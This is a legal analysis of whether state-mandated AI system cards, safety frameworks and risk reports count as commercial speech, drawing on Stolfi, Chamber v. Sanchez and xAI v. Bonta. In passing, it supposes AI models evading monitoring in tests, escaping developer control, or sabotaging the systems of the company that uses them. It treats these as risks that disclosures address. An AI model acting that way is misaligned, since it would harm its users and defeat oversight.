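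xAI complains that the Ninth Circuit's test has no limit. Consumers might like to know how Hermès prices its handbags, whether Apple's suppliers obey labour laws, or how many hours junior bankers work at Goldman Sachs, and on xAI's reading a state could compel all of those disclosures. The company had a direct interest in the outcome. Three weeks earlier, Judge Bernal had relied on *Stolfi* when he treated California's training data disclosures as commercial speech.

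Oregon's defence of its victory does little to help states with AI laws. PhRMA's *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* quotes Oregon as arguing that the decision covers only economic information about the price of a physical product in a highly regulated, longstanding industry. A frontier model is not a physical product, its industry is new, and a safety report has little to do with price. The Supreme Court could therefore side with Oregon and leave the AI question open. A ruling that confined commercial speech to literal proposals of a transaction would harm the AI laws much more.

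On 22 June the Court asked the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before it, for a brief giving the government's views (Law360, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). The Court makes such requests in about a dozen cases each term, out of thousands of petitions, according to *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge* (Morgan, 2026). Morgan, a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates for business interests, reads the request as a sign that the Court is considering taking the case. The request does not indicate who would win. As of 5 December 2026, no brief from the Solicitor General was known, and the petition appeared to be still pending.

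For now, trial judges in California have to follow *Stolfi*, *X Corp.* and *NetChoice* together. The Ninth Circuit addressed compelled business disclosures again in its split climate ruling of 9 November 2026.

### System cards, frameworks and internal assessments

The *Bolger* factors already separate the main AI documents to some extent.

| | System card for a released model | Published safety framework | Assessment of a model used only internally |
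|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an advertisement? | Usually not, though launch publicity may quote it | No | No |
| Does it refer to a particular product? | Yes | Usually not; it sets policy for a range of models | It covers a particular model, but not one on sale |
| Does the developer have an economic motive for the speech? | Arguably, since developers published cards before the law required them | Arguably, but less directly | Hardly any |

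The system card has the best chance of counting as commercial speech. It describes a particular model that customers can use, and a developer normally publishes it at launch, when it is also promoting the model. That timing helps answer xAI's argument that the lenient tests don't apply when a company is not speaking at all. *Stolfi* fits the card well except for the word "economic", since a virology score isn't economic information the way a profit figure is. But Koh also listed carcinogen warnings and phone radiation notices as commercial speech, so a court following her opinion shouldn't give that word much weight.

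Bea's dissent also leaves some room to treat the card as commercial speech. He distinguished retail product warnings from pricing strategy partly because warnings describe the products on sale. A capability score similarly describes what a model can do. He also asked whether the required content resembles what sellers otherwise disclose when they propose a sale. Large developers' earlier system cards are useful but not conclusive evidence on that point. Bea rejected a similar argument about companies that choose to explain their price increases, because a company that volunteers an explanation can decide what to leave out.

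The risk judgements in a card are less clearly commercial speech than its test scores. A virology score mainly describes the product, but a conclusion that releasing the model does not materially increase the chance of an epidemic also takes a position on a public danger, which brings it closer to the reports in *NetChoice*. A court could treat the two statements separately, much as the *X Corp.* court separated the terms of service from the category reports.

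A developer might resist that separation by citing *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988). North Carolina had required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what percentage of past donations had reached charities. The Supreme Court assumed that this statement might be commercial on its own, but applied strict scrutiny because the law required it within a fully protected charitable appeal. The state would answer that the AI laws allow a developer to combine its scores and risk judgements in a system card but do not require it to, so the developer can publish them in separate documents.

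A safety framework is harder to defend as commercial speech. A state would compare it with X's terms of service, which the Ninth Circuit thought might be commercial. But terms of service are part of the bargain with a user, while a framework is a general policy that a customer normally can't enforce. In some ways the framework is closer to the category reports, because the state chooses the subject by defining catastrophic risk. AB 587 allowed a company to answer "not applicable", but a large AI developer must address every required topic.

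The state would have two useful replies. First, *Stolfi* held that a report can be commercial even if it reveals internal decision-making, and Koh gave the example of securities filings in which companies must explain the aims of their executive pay programmes. Second, the framework governs how a developer tests and protects the models it sells. A hospital choosing between two models might reasonably want to know which company would stop a release after a bad test result. These replies could persuade a judge who follows *Stolfi*, but one who follows *X Corp.* closely would probably find the framework non-commercial.

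The internal assessment has the weakest claim of the three to being commercial speech. Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model to write its own code and reports the risk that the model will sabotage the company's systems. The report does not describe anything for sale, so it falls outside even *Stolfi*'s reference to products available for purchase. California's training data law avoids this problem because it covers models that developers make publicly available to Californians, as Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) explains. A state could argue that an internal model helps to build products and earn money, but the same is true of a company's office computers and recruitment policy. The state would do better to rely on Koh's alternative approach to government reports, though *NetChoice* would still be a serious obstacle because the court there applied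 strict scrutiny to confidential judgements about risk.

### Harm to people who never bought the product

A developer can raise a harder objection that applies even to the system card. If someone uses a model to help make a biological weapon, most of the victims will have had no part in the sale. The customer wants to know whether the model is useful, and might even regard a high virology score as a recommendation. The people most interested in the danger are officials, journalists, voters and potential victims. On this view, the report informs citizens more than buyers, and so is part of public debate, where First Amendment protection is strongest. *Stolfi* is only a partial answer, because Oregon passed its law expressly to help buyers negotiate, and AI customers do not use pandemic risk to negotiate subscription prices.

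One reply is that governments already require product disclosures about harm to others. The cigarette warnings that the Fifth Circuit upheld in 2024 include one stating that tobacco smoke causes fatal lung disease in nonsmokers. In *Environmental Defense Center v. EPA* (2003), the Ninth Circuit upheld a federal rule that made operators of municipal storm sewers educate the public about the dangers of dumping waste. That rule was even less about protecting consumers, since pollution from a storm drain harms people downstream. Koh cited the case because the court had relied on the policy behind the commercial speech doctrine, describing the operators as market participants who had to tell the public how to dispose of toxins safely. The precedent helps the states but is imperfect, because a sewer operator teaching residents about waste is quite different from a company describing what it sells.

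Companies also have to report chemical use, medical device injuries, environmental spills and transport accidents, often to protect people who aren't their customers. A rule that speech about third-party harm can never be commercial could put some of those requirements in doubt. But their being common doesn't prove that the reports are commercial speech, because some of the requirements may be lawful for other reasons.

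Buyers also have more at stake than the objection implies. One kind of catastrophe the AI statutes cover is a model escaping its developer's or user's control, and the user may be a customer. A bank that gives a model access to its payment systems needs to know whether the model has evaded monitoring in tests. This argument is strong for loss of control and for cyberattacks that a model carries out itself, but weaker for biological weapons, which endanger an ordinary customer about as much as everyone else.

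The same information can also serve both audiences. The Knight First Amendment Institute, supporting a relaxed standard in the xAI appeal, argues that transparency laws help people make informed decisions "as both consumers and citizens". *Bolger* supports this argument, since it treated pamphlets about family planning as commercial speech even though they discussed matters of public concern. But the argument needs a limit, because if any fact that might interest a conscientious buyer is commercial, then so is a clothing company's electricity bill, one of xAI's examples.

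A court could limit commercial speech to statements about what a product is and does, excluding the company's private reasoning and most of the history of how it made the product. Statements about a truck's danger to pedestrians would qualify, even though the pedestrians didn't buy the truck, and so would a released model's score on a dangerous-capability evaluation. Training data would be a borderline case, so California has reason to want a broader rule in its dispute with xAI. The framework would still be hard to classify as commercial speech, because much of it describes how the developer decides which risks are acceptable. To show that it qualifies, a state would need evidence that customers consult frameworks when choosing a model.

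## What did the Ninth Circuit's climate disclosure ruling decide, and how far does it reach AI reports?

On 9 November 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California laws that make large companies report on climate change. The court found that California may require a company to report its own emissions, but probably may not require it to estimate other people's emissions or explain how climate change threatens its business. The ruling matters for AI because the laws demanded both measurements and judgements about the future, and the court treated them differently.

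### The two laws

SB 253, the Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act, covers companies that do business in California and have annual revenue above $1 billion. They must disclose their greenhouse gas emissions every year in three categories. Scope 1 is emissions from sources the company owns or controls. Scope 2 is emissions from the electricity, steam, heating and cooling it buys. Scope 3 is other indirect emissions across its value chain, including those of suppliers and customers. For a carmaker, emissions from gas burned in its paint shop are Scope 1, those from purchased power for its assembly line are Scope 2, and those from a supplier's steel furnace or cars already sold are Scope 3.

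SB 261, the Climate-Related Financial Risk Act, requires companies with revenue above $500 million to publish a report every two years on the financial risks that climate change poses to them. The court estimated that SB 253 applies to about 1,971 companies and SB 261 to about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

### From the trial court to the ruling

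The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued in 2024, arguing that the laws compelled speech, conflicted with the federal Clean Air Act and burdened trade between states. On 13 August 2025, Judge Otis Wright of the federal trial court in Los Angeles refused a preliminary injunction. He found that both laws regulate commercial speech.

The Chamber appealed and asked the Ninth Circuit to block the laws in the meantime. The first SB 261 reports were due on 1 January 2026, but the court scheduled the argument for later that month, so on 10 November the Chamber applied to the Supreme Court. Eight days later the Ninth Circuit blocked SB 261 and left SB 253 in force. Its order, *United States of America Chamber of Commerce v. Randolph* (2025), is two sentences long and gives no reasons. The Chamber withdrew its Supreme Court application the next day. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit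 Enjoins Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261* (2025) pointed out that nobody could tell whether the judges expected the Chamber to win or merely thought a pause was fairer.

Judges Jacqueline Nguyen, Mark Bennett and Kiyo Matsumoto heard the argument on 9 January 2026. FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit’s SB 261 Oral Argument* describes them testing the line between standardised factual data and narrative that depends on judgement. Mondaq's *What's Next for SB 253 and SB 261* records one lawyer's suggestion that a company can disclose supply problems caused by the war in Ukraine without commenting on the war. This helped the state because it implied that a company could report a climate risk without taking a position on climate policy, but the court eventually decided that SB 261 required more than such neutral reporting.

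Nguyen wrote the opinion. Stempel's *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Reuters, 2026) reports that all three judges agreed SB 261 would probably fail, but Bennett would have blocked both laws. California therefore kept SB 253's Scope 1 and 2 rules by two votes to one. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) describes Bennett as concurring in the judgment in part, which normally means a judge accepts a result without adopting all of the majority's reasoning.

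The case now returns to Judge Wright, who must decide whether the Scope 3 rule is severable from the rest of SB 253. If it isn't, the whole law could fall, including the requirement to file Scope 1 and 2 figures, which were due on 10 November, the day after the ruling. Either side could also ask a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal. WilmerHale put the usual deadline for that at about 23 November, and no request was known as of 5 December. The Chamber has said it will seek permanent injunctions.

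### Three duties and three answers

| | Scopes 1 and 2 (SB 253) | Scope 3 (SB 253) | Climate risk report (SB 261) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial speech? | Yes | No | No |
| Test applied | Central Hudson | Strict scrutiny | Strict scrutiny |
| Why the speech is or isn't commercial | Facts about the company's own operations that bear on investment | Other people's conduct, too loosely connected with the company's operations and investment in it | Subjective judgements on a contested subject |
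| Why the duty passed or failed | It directly advances substantial interests | Inaccurate data and a remote link to investors' decisions | The state had less restrictive ways to inform investors and cut emissions |
| Likely constitutional? | Yes | No | No |

The court called the Scope 1 and 2 figures commercial speech, even though they do not describe anything the company sells. It reasoned that investors buy and sell stakes in companies and that emissions can affect returns. The court wrote, as quoted by WilmerHale, that the figures "function like product warnings in capital markets". It also stressed that the law did not require a company to accept blame for its emissions, attach moral significance to them or endorse California's climate policy.

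California then had to satisfy the Central Hudson test. The court accepted that the state had substantial interests in giving investors accurate emissions data and in reducing emissions. It credited studies finding that mandatory Scope 1 and 2 reporting cut emissions by about 7 to 8 percent, which is stronger evidence than most disclosure laws have. The court rejected the Chamber's arguments that the state should have covered only public companies or estimated the emissions itself.

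The state's third interest, preventing misleading speech, failed for lack of evidence. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the record did not show companies routinely misleading people when they discussed climate change. The court also did not think it inherently misleading for a company to lobby against climate legislation while promoting a green brand. This finding did not affect the outcome, because the court applied Central Hudson without deciding whether the more lenient Zauderer test was available. It could matter in an AI case if the judge limits Zauderer to correcting deception. The state would then need examples of developers misleading the public, and a developer advertising its commitment to safety while opposing safety bills would be a weak example.

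The court found that Scope 3 disclosures are not commercial speech because they concern "diffuse third-party conduct in the value chain". It assumed that California's interests were compelling but still found the rule badly tailored. A company would have to collect figures from its suppliers and contractors or use industry averages and proxy data, and the court found neither method accurate enough to justify the burden. It also found that the effect of those emissions on the company's own prospects was too remote to be much use to an investor, and that California had offered no relevant evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions.

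The Chamber's proposal that the state estimate Scope 1 and 2 emissions did not persuade the court, but for Scope 3 the court counted state-generated estimates among the less burdensome alternatives that California should have used. The choice of test alone probably explains the different results on this point.

SB 261 failed because of the judgements it required companies to report. According to Morrison Foerster, the court contrasted these with historical emissions, which a company can report as fact. Companies had to predict uncertain events such as new legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations. They also had to use a state-prescribed framework to assess how climate change should influence their business models and planning. Stempel quotes the court as calling these judgements "value-laden" and the subject "politically fraught". Applying strict scrutiny, the court thought California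 could instead have encouraged voluntary disclosure or regulated emissions directly.

### A system card under the same analysis

No court is known to have applied *Sanchez* to an AI report, so any comparison is an inference from the reasoning. Suppose a developer releases a model with a system card that makes three statements:

- The model answered 70 of 100 virology questions correctly, and trained virologists averaged 45.
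- The developer expects a few users a year to make a serious attempt at producing a dangerous virus, and thinks the model would save some of them several months.
- With filters on biology questions in place, the developer considers the remaining risk of an epidemic acceptable, and it will add stronger security if the next model scores above 85.

**The virology score** resembles Scope 1 and 2 emissions. It is a past measurement of something the developer controls, and publishing it does not require the developer to admit fault or support any policy. The comparison holds even if an outside laboratory ran the test. Scope 2 emissions come from someone else's power station, but the court treated them as part of the reporting company's own operations because the company used the power.

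The score gives the state a stronger case in one respect, because it describes the product that customers are paying for, whereas a carmaker's factory emissions don't describe how the car drives. The state could defend the disclosure as information for buyers, without relying on investors. The comparison is weaker on measurement. A tonne of carbon dioxide means the same thing whoever reports it, but a score of 70 out of 100 depends on which questions the developer chose and how hard it tried to get good answers from the model. California's evidence will also be difficult to match, since a state can't easily show that publishing virology scores has measurably reduced the number of epidemics.

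**The estimate about users** has much in common with Scope 3. It concerns people the developer doesn't control, and the developer can't find out most of the relevant facts. A company that runs its model on its own servers may see a suspicious conversation but not what happens afterwards in a laboratory. A company that lets anyone download its model's weights may not even see the conversation. Both would have to estimate from proxies, such as the number of people with the right training. That is close to the method the court found too inaccurate for Scope 3.

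The court rejected the Scope 3 rule without making an exception for emissions from a company's own products, such as exhaust from a carmaker's cars. That makes it harder to defend a required misuse estimate on the ground that it concerns the developer's own product. A better distinction is between measurements and forecasts. A carmaker can measure a car's fuel consumption before selling it, but can only forecast how far its owners will drive. Similarly, a developer can measure a model's capability score but can only forecast misuse.

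The state would have a better argument on tailoring. The court thought a supplier's emissions were only remotely related to an investor's returns. The AI laws are meant to reduce the chance that someone uses a model to make a weapon, so disclosing that chance is much more closely related to their purpose. But this argument helps only if the judge applies strict scrutiny, and the state would then still have to show that nothing less burdensome would work.

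A developer could also report misuse it has already dealt with, such as the number of accounts it closed for seeking help with weapons. That number describes the company's own conduct, so it looks more like Scope 1. Requiring it still carries some legal risk, because *X Corp.* also involved enforcement figures, and the Ninth Circuit ruled against California on those as well as on the descriptions of moderation policy (Goldman 2024, *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*).

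**The conclusion about acceptable risk** is the statement most exposed to the court's reasoning on SB 261. It predicts an uncertain future, and the word "acceptable" expresses a value judgement about how much danger other people should bear. The promise to tighten security above a score of 85 is a decision about how a risk should influence the company's plans, and the court said California could not make companies disclose such decisions. Safety frameworks consist mostly of promises like this.

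SB 261 required companies to report what a changing climate might do to them, while the AI laws require developers to report what their models might do to everyone else. Governments more commonly require statements about a product's dangers than about corporate strategy. The AI laws also let each developer choose its own methods and thresholds, so its conclusions are more its own than those of a company following a prescribed framework. Still, the state should not rely too heavily on the difference in subject. SB 261's reporting requirement failed even though telling investors about threats to a company's finances sounds at least as commercial as telling the public about threats to strangers.

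Parts of the narrative might survive even if the rest does not. "We added filters to biology questions in March" is a fact about the past, even though it appears in a passage about risk. It is less certain that a court would separate it from the rest. SB 261 required other information besides the subjective assessments, according to the passage WilmerHale quotes, but the court found the entire law likely unconstitutional. SB 253 was easier to divide because the statute distinguishes between emissions scopes. The AI laws list risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators as separate items, which gives a judge a basis for dividing the requirements.

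*Sanchez* also gives states a new argument that reports on models a developer uses only internally are commercial speech, since Scope 1 figures qualified without describing a product. Investors would want to know if a model that writes the company's code had attempted sabotage in tests. But the AI laws keep summaries of internal-use assessments confidential, and summaries that only the state reads can't help investors decide whether to buy shares.

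### Are AI risk reports now in danger?

A developer planning to sue in California could reasonably argue that the ruling's reasoning covers AI reports. Little of the court's objection to SB 261 depended on the details of climate science. The judges objected to compulsory predictions and value judgements on a politically disputed subject, and a summary of catastrophic risk contains both. In *NetChoice*, *X Corp.* and now *Sanchez*, the Ninth Circuit has ruled against three California reporting duties that it thought made companies express opinions. An Obama appointee wrote the *Sanchez* opinion, and judges appointed by Presidents George W. Bush and Trump agreed with the result, so a state can't dismiss the ruling as partisan.

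The court's suggested alternatives would also make AI reporting requirements harder to defend. Stempel reports that the panel thought California could have circulated disclosures that companies already make. A challenger could similarly propose that the state collect developers' voluntary system cards on a website. Under strict scrutiny, California would need to prove its legislature's finding that voluntary reports were inconsistent and incomplete, and explain why incentives could not fix the problem. The court's other suggestion, direct regulation, would be awkward for developers to propose, since many of them would rather write reports than have the state decide which models they may release.

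Limiting *Sanchez* to climate policy isn't persuasive, because the court had already found similar faults in laws on other subjects. Judges who thought climate risk too contested for compulsory opinions would probably see the same problem with the chance that AI causes mass deaths. Those who read the ruling narrowly can also argue that it covers, at most, reports about a company as a whole.

Limiting the ruling to company-wide reports is much more plausible. SB 261 required an account of a firm's entire strategy, whereas a system card describes one model that customers can use. Koh's opinion in *Stolfi*, which still binds later panels, treated explanations of drug price increases as commercial speech. That would be hard to reconcile with *Sanchez* if *Sanchez* prohibited every disclosure that involves some judgement. A judge could reconcile the two by treating explanations about a particular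 product as commercial speech and general statements about corporate strategy as noncommercial. A developer's finding that its model can't yet guide a novice through making a nerve agent would then be closer to *Stolfi*, because it is a technical judgement about what the product does.

That distinction helps system cards more than it helps frameworks. Because a framework sets general policy, it is a company-wide report even on the narrower reading of *Sanchez*. The state could say that the framework's purpose is to control dangerous products, but a judge could easily compare it with SB 261.

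In California, *Sanchez* makes a requirement to report test results more likely to survive a compelled speech challenge, and a requirement to report conclusions about acceptable risk less likely to. The product-based argument could still save a required risk summary that stays close to what a particular model can do, but a state would be unwise to rely on it for predictions about users or a developer's general policy. The ruling is preliminary, and better evidence at trial could change the result on Scope 3 or SB 261 without changing the court's account of what makes speech commercial.

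The Ninth Circuit may soon have to apply that account to an AI law. It heard xAI's appeal over California's training data law nine days after deciding *Sanchez*. That law requires developers to disclose what went into a model, not how dangerous the model is, so the judges could decide the case on the Scope 1 and 2 reasoning without addressing risk judgements.

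## What has the first challenge to an AI transparency law shown?

In *xAI v. Bonta*, xAI is suing to stop California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, from enforcing the state's training data law, AB 2013, against it. xAI has lost so far, but a judge thought its free speech claim might succeed, and its appeal is now before the Ninth Circuit. According to Transformer, the company has since become SpaceXAI, though the case keeps the old name.

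### What AB 2013 requires

AB 2013 became law in September 2024 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released to the Californian public since the start of 2022, whether free or paid. There is no minimum company size, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, points out, so a two-person start-up has the same duty as OpenAI. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its website, covering at least these twelve topics:

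| Subject | What the developer must state |
|---|---|
| Origin | Sources or owners of the datasets; whether it bought or licensed them |
| Content | Number of data points, in ranges if it likes; types of data points; whether they include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material; whether they include personal information; whether they include aggregate consumer information; whether it used synthetic data |
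| Dates | When it collected the data; when it first used them |
| Purpose | How the datasets further the system's intended purpose; whether it cleaned or modified them, and why |

Systems used only for security, for flying aircraft or for national defence are exempt.

The statute doesn't specify how much detail a company must give about the sources of its training data, and much of xAI's lawsuit depends on how much is required. For example, a company that trains a legal chatbot on ten million court opinions and briefs could describe its sources as "public websites and licensed databases" or name every database.

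AB 2013 also has no penalties of its own. California would probably enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law. As of January 2026, the attorney general had neither issued guidance nor started any enforcement, according to *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026).

### The complaint and the disclosure

xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It claimed that AB 2013 compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, takes its trade secrets without compensation, and is too vague to follow. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law (1)* (2025) quotes the complaint as calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime".

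The next day xAI posted a disclosure anyway, naming broad groups of sources such as public internet data and third-party material. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company called the disclosure a precaution that revealed no trade secrets, and said California might still demand more. xAI published it in a document titled "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework", which is close to SB 53's term for a safety framework. The company seems to have put the summary it was suing over in the same document as a framework it has not challenged.

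The trade secret claim covered the sources of xAI's data, the size of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them. xAI gave legal data as an example in its motion. Many developers train on court websites, but a developer that finds a less obvious source, or assembles a collection of private briefs, may build a better legal model. If it has to name that source, its rivals will know what to acquire.

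OpenAI and Anthropic posted disclosures and did not sue. OpenAI's disclosure is very general and lists public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Sokhansanj argues that if the attorney general accepts such summaries, xAI will struggle to show that complying reveals anything valuable. That seems right, but the attorney general had not said whether such summaries were acceptable, so xAI could not be sure that its own was.

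### Judge Bernal's order

Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request for an injunction on 4 March 2026, but he first found that the company had standing, meaning a real or threatened injury that a court could remedy. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he found standing because xAI had partly complied and clearly wanted to disclose no more, while California would not rule out enforcing the law against it. The same reasoning could help a frontier developer publish its test scores, withhold its conclusions about risk, and challenge the rest of the requirement before the attorney general objected.

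xAI did worse on trade secrets. Bernal accepted that details of a dataset could be a trade secret, but the complaint was mostly about the industry in general. It acknowledged that many companies' datasets overlap, and never alleged that xAI's were unique, unusually large or small, or cleaned in a distinctive way. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes him as ruling on the complaint "as pled", which leaves xAI free to try again with specifics.

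On the free speech claim, Bernal treated AB 2013 as a requirement to speak directly to the public rather than report to the government. He read *Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit's drug price decision, to mean that such a requirement generally faces strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial.

Bernal then found that the speech was probably commercial. In the passages reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, he reasoned that the summaries help people choose between xAI's model and a competitor's. Someone who wants medical answers, for example, might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data, which is not a political matter. xAI argued that California really wanted to expose "biased" data and so influence the output of xAI's models. Bernal replied that the language xAI quoted came from a labour federation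 that supported the bill, not from a legislator or the statute. He also found nothing in the text to suggest a plan to regulate models according to their training data.

Next he chose the Central Hudson test over Zauderer because the case did not concern misleading advertising. This is the least secure part of the order, since the Ninth Circuit had already held, in the case about Berkeley's mobile phone notices, that Zauderer is not limited to preventing deception. Bernal also wrote that xAI wanted the Zauderer test, although that test favours the state and xAI's motion asked for strict scrutiny. PPC Land repeats this and wrongly calls Zauderer the stricter test.

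Applying Central Hudson, Bernal thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But he noted that consumer curiosity alone is generally not a substantial state interest. Later evidence might show that the summaries are of little use, or that California asked for more than it needed. He concluded that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing", but not the likelihood that an injunction requires.

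A serious objection to that conclusion is that *Central Hudson* puts the burden of proof on the state. If the evidence was too limited to tell, then arguably California hadn't met its burden and Bernal was wrong to hold the lack of evidence against the challenger. In *NIFLA*, the Supreme Court held missing evidence against California at the same early stage.

The vagueness claim failed because Bernal thought the list of topics made up for the imprecision of "high-level summary". xAI had also used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without difficulty. The company asked whether the law covers systems that a developer licenses from someone else, but hadn't alleged that it licensed any. Bernal left that question open, along with how data used in "training" differs from data used in "development", which the statute mentions separately.

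### The appeal

xAI filed its opening brief in May and called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. Its best argument is the one about the burden of proof. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), xAI says consumer curiosity was the only interest California asserted before Bernal, and that he refused the injunction by speculating about what the state might someday prove.

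xAI also argues that the summaries are not commercial speech at all, because they propose no transaction and it has no economic motive to publish them. It tries to distinguish *Stolfi* as a case about reports to the government, and compares AB 2013 to the content moderation reports in *X Corp.* It focuses on the two topics that ask about the "intended purpose" of the data and of any cleaning, since those ask for reasons as well as facts.

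California answers that the summaries are factual product disclosures that help people compare systems and work out where a model's biases or limitations come from. It says the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI still hasn't identified a trade secret it would have to publish. In its September reply, xAI said that rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial account of its sources.

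Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), writing for a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups, urges the court to apply Zauderer instead of the test Bernal chose. The coalition contends that xAI has dropped its earlier argument that the summaries are controversial or not factual. If so, California should win fairly easily once the court accepts that the speech is commercial and that Zauderer applies. The brief also has a good answer on economic motive, which is that governments require disclosure because companies would rather not disclose, as when a drug manufacturer has to publish side effects.

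The coalition adds public health, child safety and privacy to the state's interests. For example, a summary might help the public find out whether a developer trained on a dataset known to contain images of child sexual abuse. Those interests come from the legislative record, but they may not help California under Central Hudson, where courts normally consider only the interests that the state itself puts forward. The coalition also argues that "bias" often describes a technical fault, not a political leaning. A traffic model trained only on weekday data, for instance, will make bad predictions for Sundays.

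The Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief that also favours relaxed review and argues that AB 2013 doesn't appear to burden xAI's speech unduly. The institute's support helps California because the judges can't easily dismiss a free speech organisation's position as indifference to the First Amendment.

A group of AI researchers warned that undisclosed training data can hide benchmark contamination, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). Contamination happens when a model trains on questions later used to test it. A model that has already seen a virology exam may score well from memory, so a reader needs to know something about its training to interpret the score. A high-level summary of the training data would help only a little, because it wouldn't normally list individual test questions.

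Supporters of the law call the summary an ingredient label, while xAI compares its data to the formula for Coca-Cola (Swift, 2026, *xAI challenge to California AI training transparency law has national significance*). The two comparisons are compatible, because a can of Coca-Cola lists its ingredients without revealing the formula, using vague entries such as "natural flavors". xAI's trade secret claim is weak if California accepts similarly vague entries, but much stronger if the state requires named sources and exact quantities.

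The Ninth Circuit heard argument on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI, which cites Reuters. The question echoes xAI's argument, in its Supreme Court brief on drug prices, that the Ninth Circuit's approach has no limit. Judges often press the side they are inclined to support, so the question is weak evidence of how Forrest will vote. But it suggests that a state defending any AI report should be ready to propose a limit stricter than "anything a consumer might find useful".

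The court had published no decision by 28 November, and none was known as of 5 December. AB 2013 remains in force, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case.

### What each ruling would mean for capability reports

A ruling for California under Zauderer would help the frontier AI laws most. The court would have to hold that a summary on a developer's website is commercial speech, and that Zauderer's lenient test applies even when nobody has advertised misleadingly. If a judge found a virology score factual and uncontroversial, a state could then defend requiring its publication under the same test, without proving that publishing scores prevents attacks. The ruling would help less with required risk judgements, because a decision that a count of data points is factual would do little to establish that a forecast is factual.

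The Ninth Circuit could instead uphold the order under Central Hudson. This is probably the most likely result, because the court used that test in both *Stolfi* and its November climate ruling, and each time avoided deciding whether Zauderer applied. Such a ruling would confirm that at least some AI disclosures are commercial speech, but each new reporting duty would need its own evidence. Transformer notes that even this intermediate test would give companies a stronger basis to sue and might delay legislation.

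A reversal that applied strict scrutiny would do the most damage. If a list of data sources for a product on the market isn't commercial speech, a state would struggle to argue that the product's score on a virology test is commercial speech. Most of SB 53's public reporting would then face strict scrutiny too. An order protecting xAI would cover only xAI, but trial judges in California would have to apply a published opinion's reasoning to other companies.

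The panel can't overrule *Stolfi*, though, so it would have to distinguish this case from it. It might rely on the difference between reporting to the government and speaking to the public. That distinction is thin, since Oregon published the drug price reports it received, and *Stolfi* listed public warnings among its examples of commercial speech. The court could more plausibly object only to the two topics about purpose. Such a ruling would threaten requirements to disclose safety frameworks and risk judgements, which contain many reasons, but would have little effect on requirements to report test scores.

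The court could also rule narrowly. It might uphold the order because xAI hasn't identified anything it would have to disclose beyond what it has already posted, which wouldn't change SB 53's legal position. Or it might send the case back because Bernal didn't require California to prove its case. States would then know to have their evidence ready when a company sues. California has more to cite for SB 53, which opens with findings about inconsistent voluntary reporting, than for AB 2013, which has no statement of purpose. But those findings don't prove that mandatory reports reduce danger.

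Transformer expects rulings on trade secrets or vagueness to threaten other AI laws less. That is convincing for trade secrets, since SB 53 lets developers redact them and AB 2013 has no such provision. It is less convincing for vagueness, because SB 53 also doesn't specify how detailed a summary of a risk assessment must be, and a large developer that guesses wrong risks a fine.

### How training data summaries differ from capability reports

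xAI has given states a useful argument for capability reports. xAI told Bernal that consumers care far more about how a model performs than about its datasets. It cited its own model card for Grok 4 Fast, which describes tests of political bias and of how the model responds when a user asks for a wrong answer, and said such tests help consumers judge whether a model is worthwhile. A state could quote this if xAI ever challenged a duty to publish test results. xAI could reply that it meant tests resembling ordinary use, and few customers ask a chatbot to help them grow a virus.

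Capability scores also reveal less to competitors than data sources do. A rival that learns where xAI got its data can try to get the same data, but knowing that Grok scored 70 on a virology test doesn't tell it how to build a model that does as well. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology cites model cards from xAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to show that AB 2013 isn't a heavy burden. Those cards are even better evidence that a law requiring capability reports wouldn't be one, because much of their purpose is to report test results.

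AB 2013 is also easier for California to defend than SB 53 because it mostly requires developers to disclose facts about the past, such as whether a dataset contains personal information. They need not say whether that is dangerous. A victory for AB 2013 therefore wouldn't settle whether a state can require the conclusions about catastrophic risk in SB 53's reports. Bernal also relied on the summaries' value to people choosing a model, which is a weaker justification for reporting dangers that fall mainly on others.

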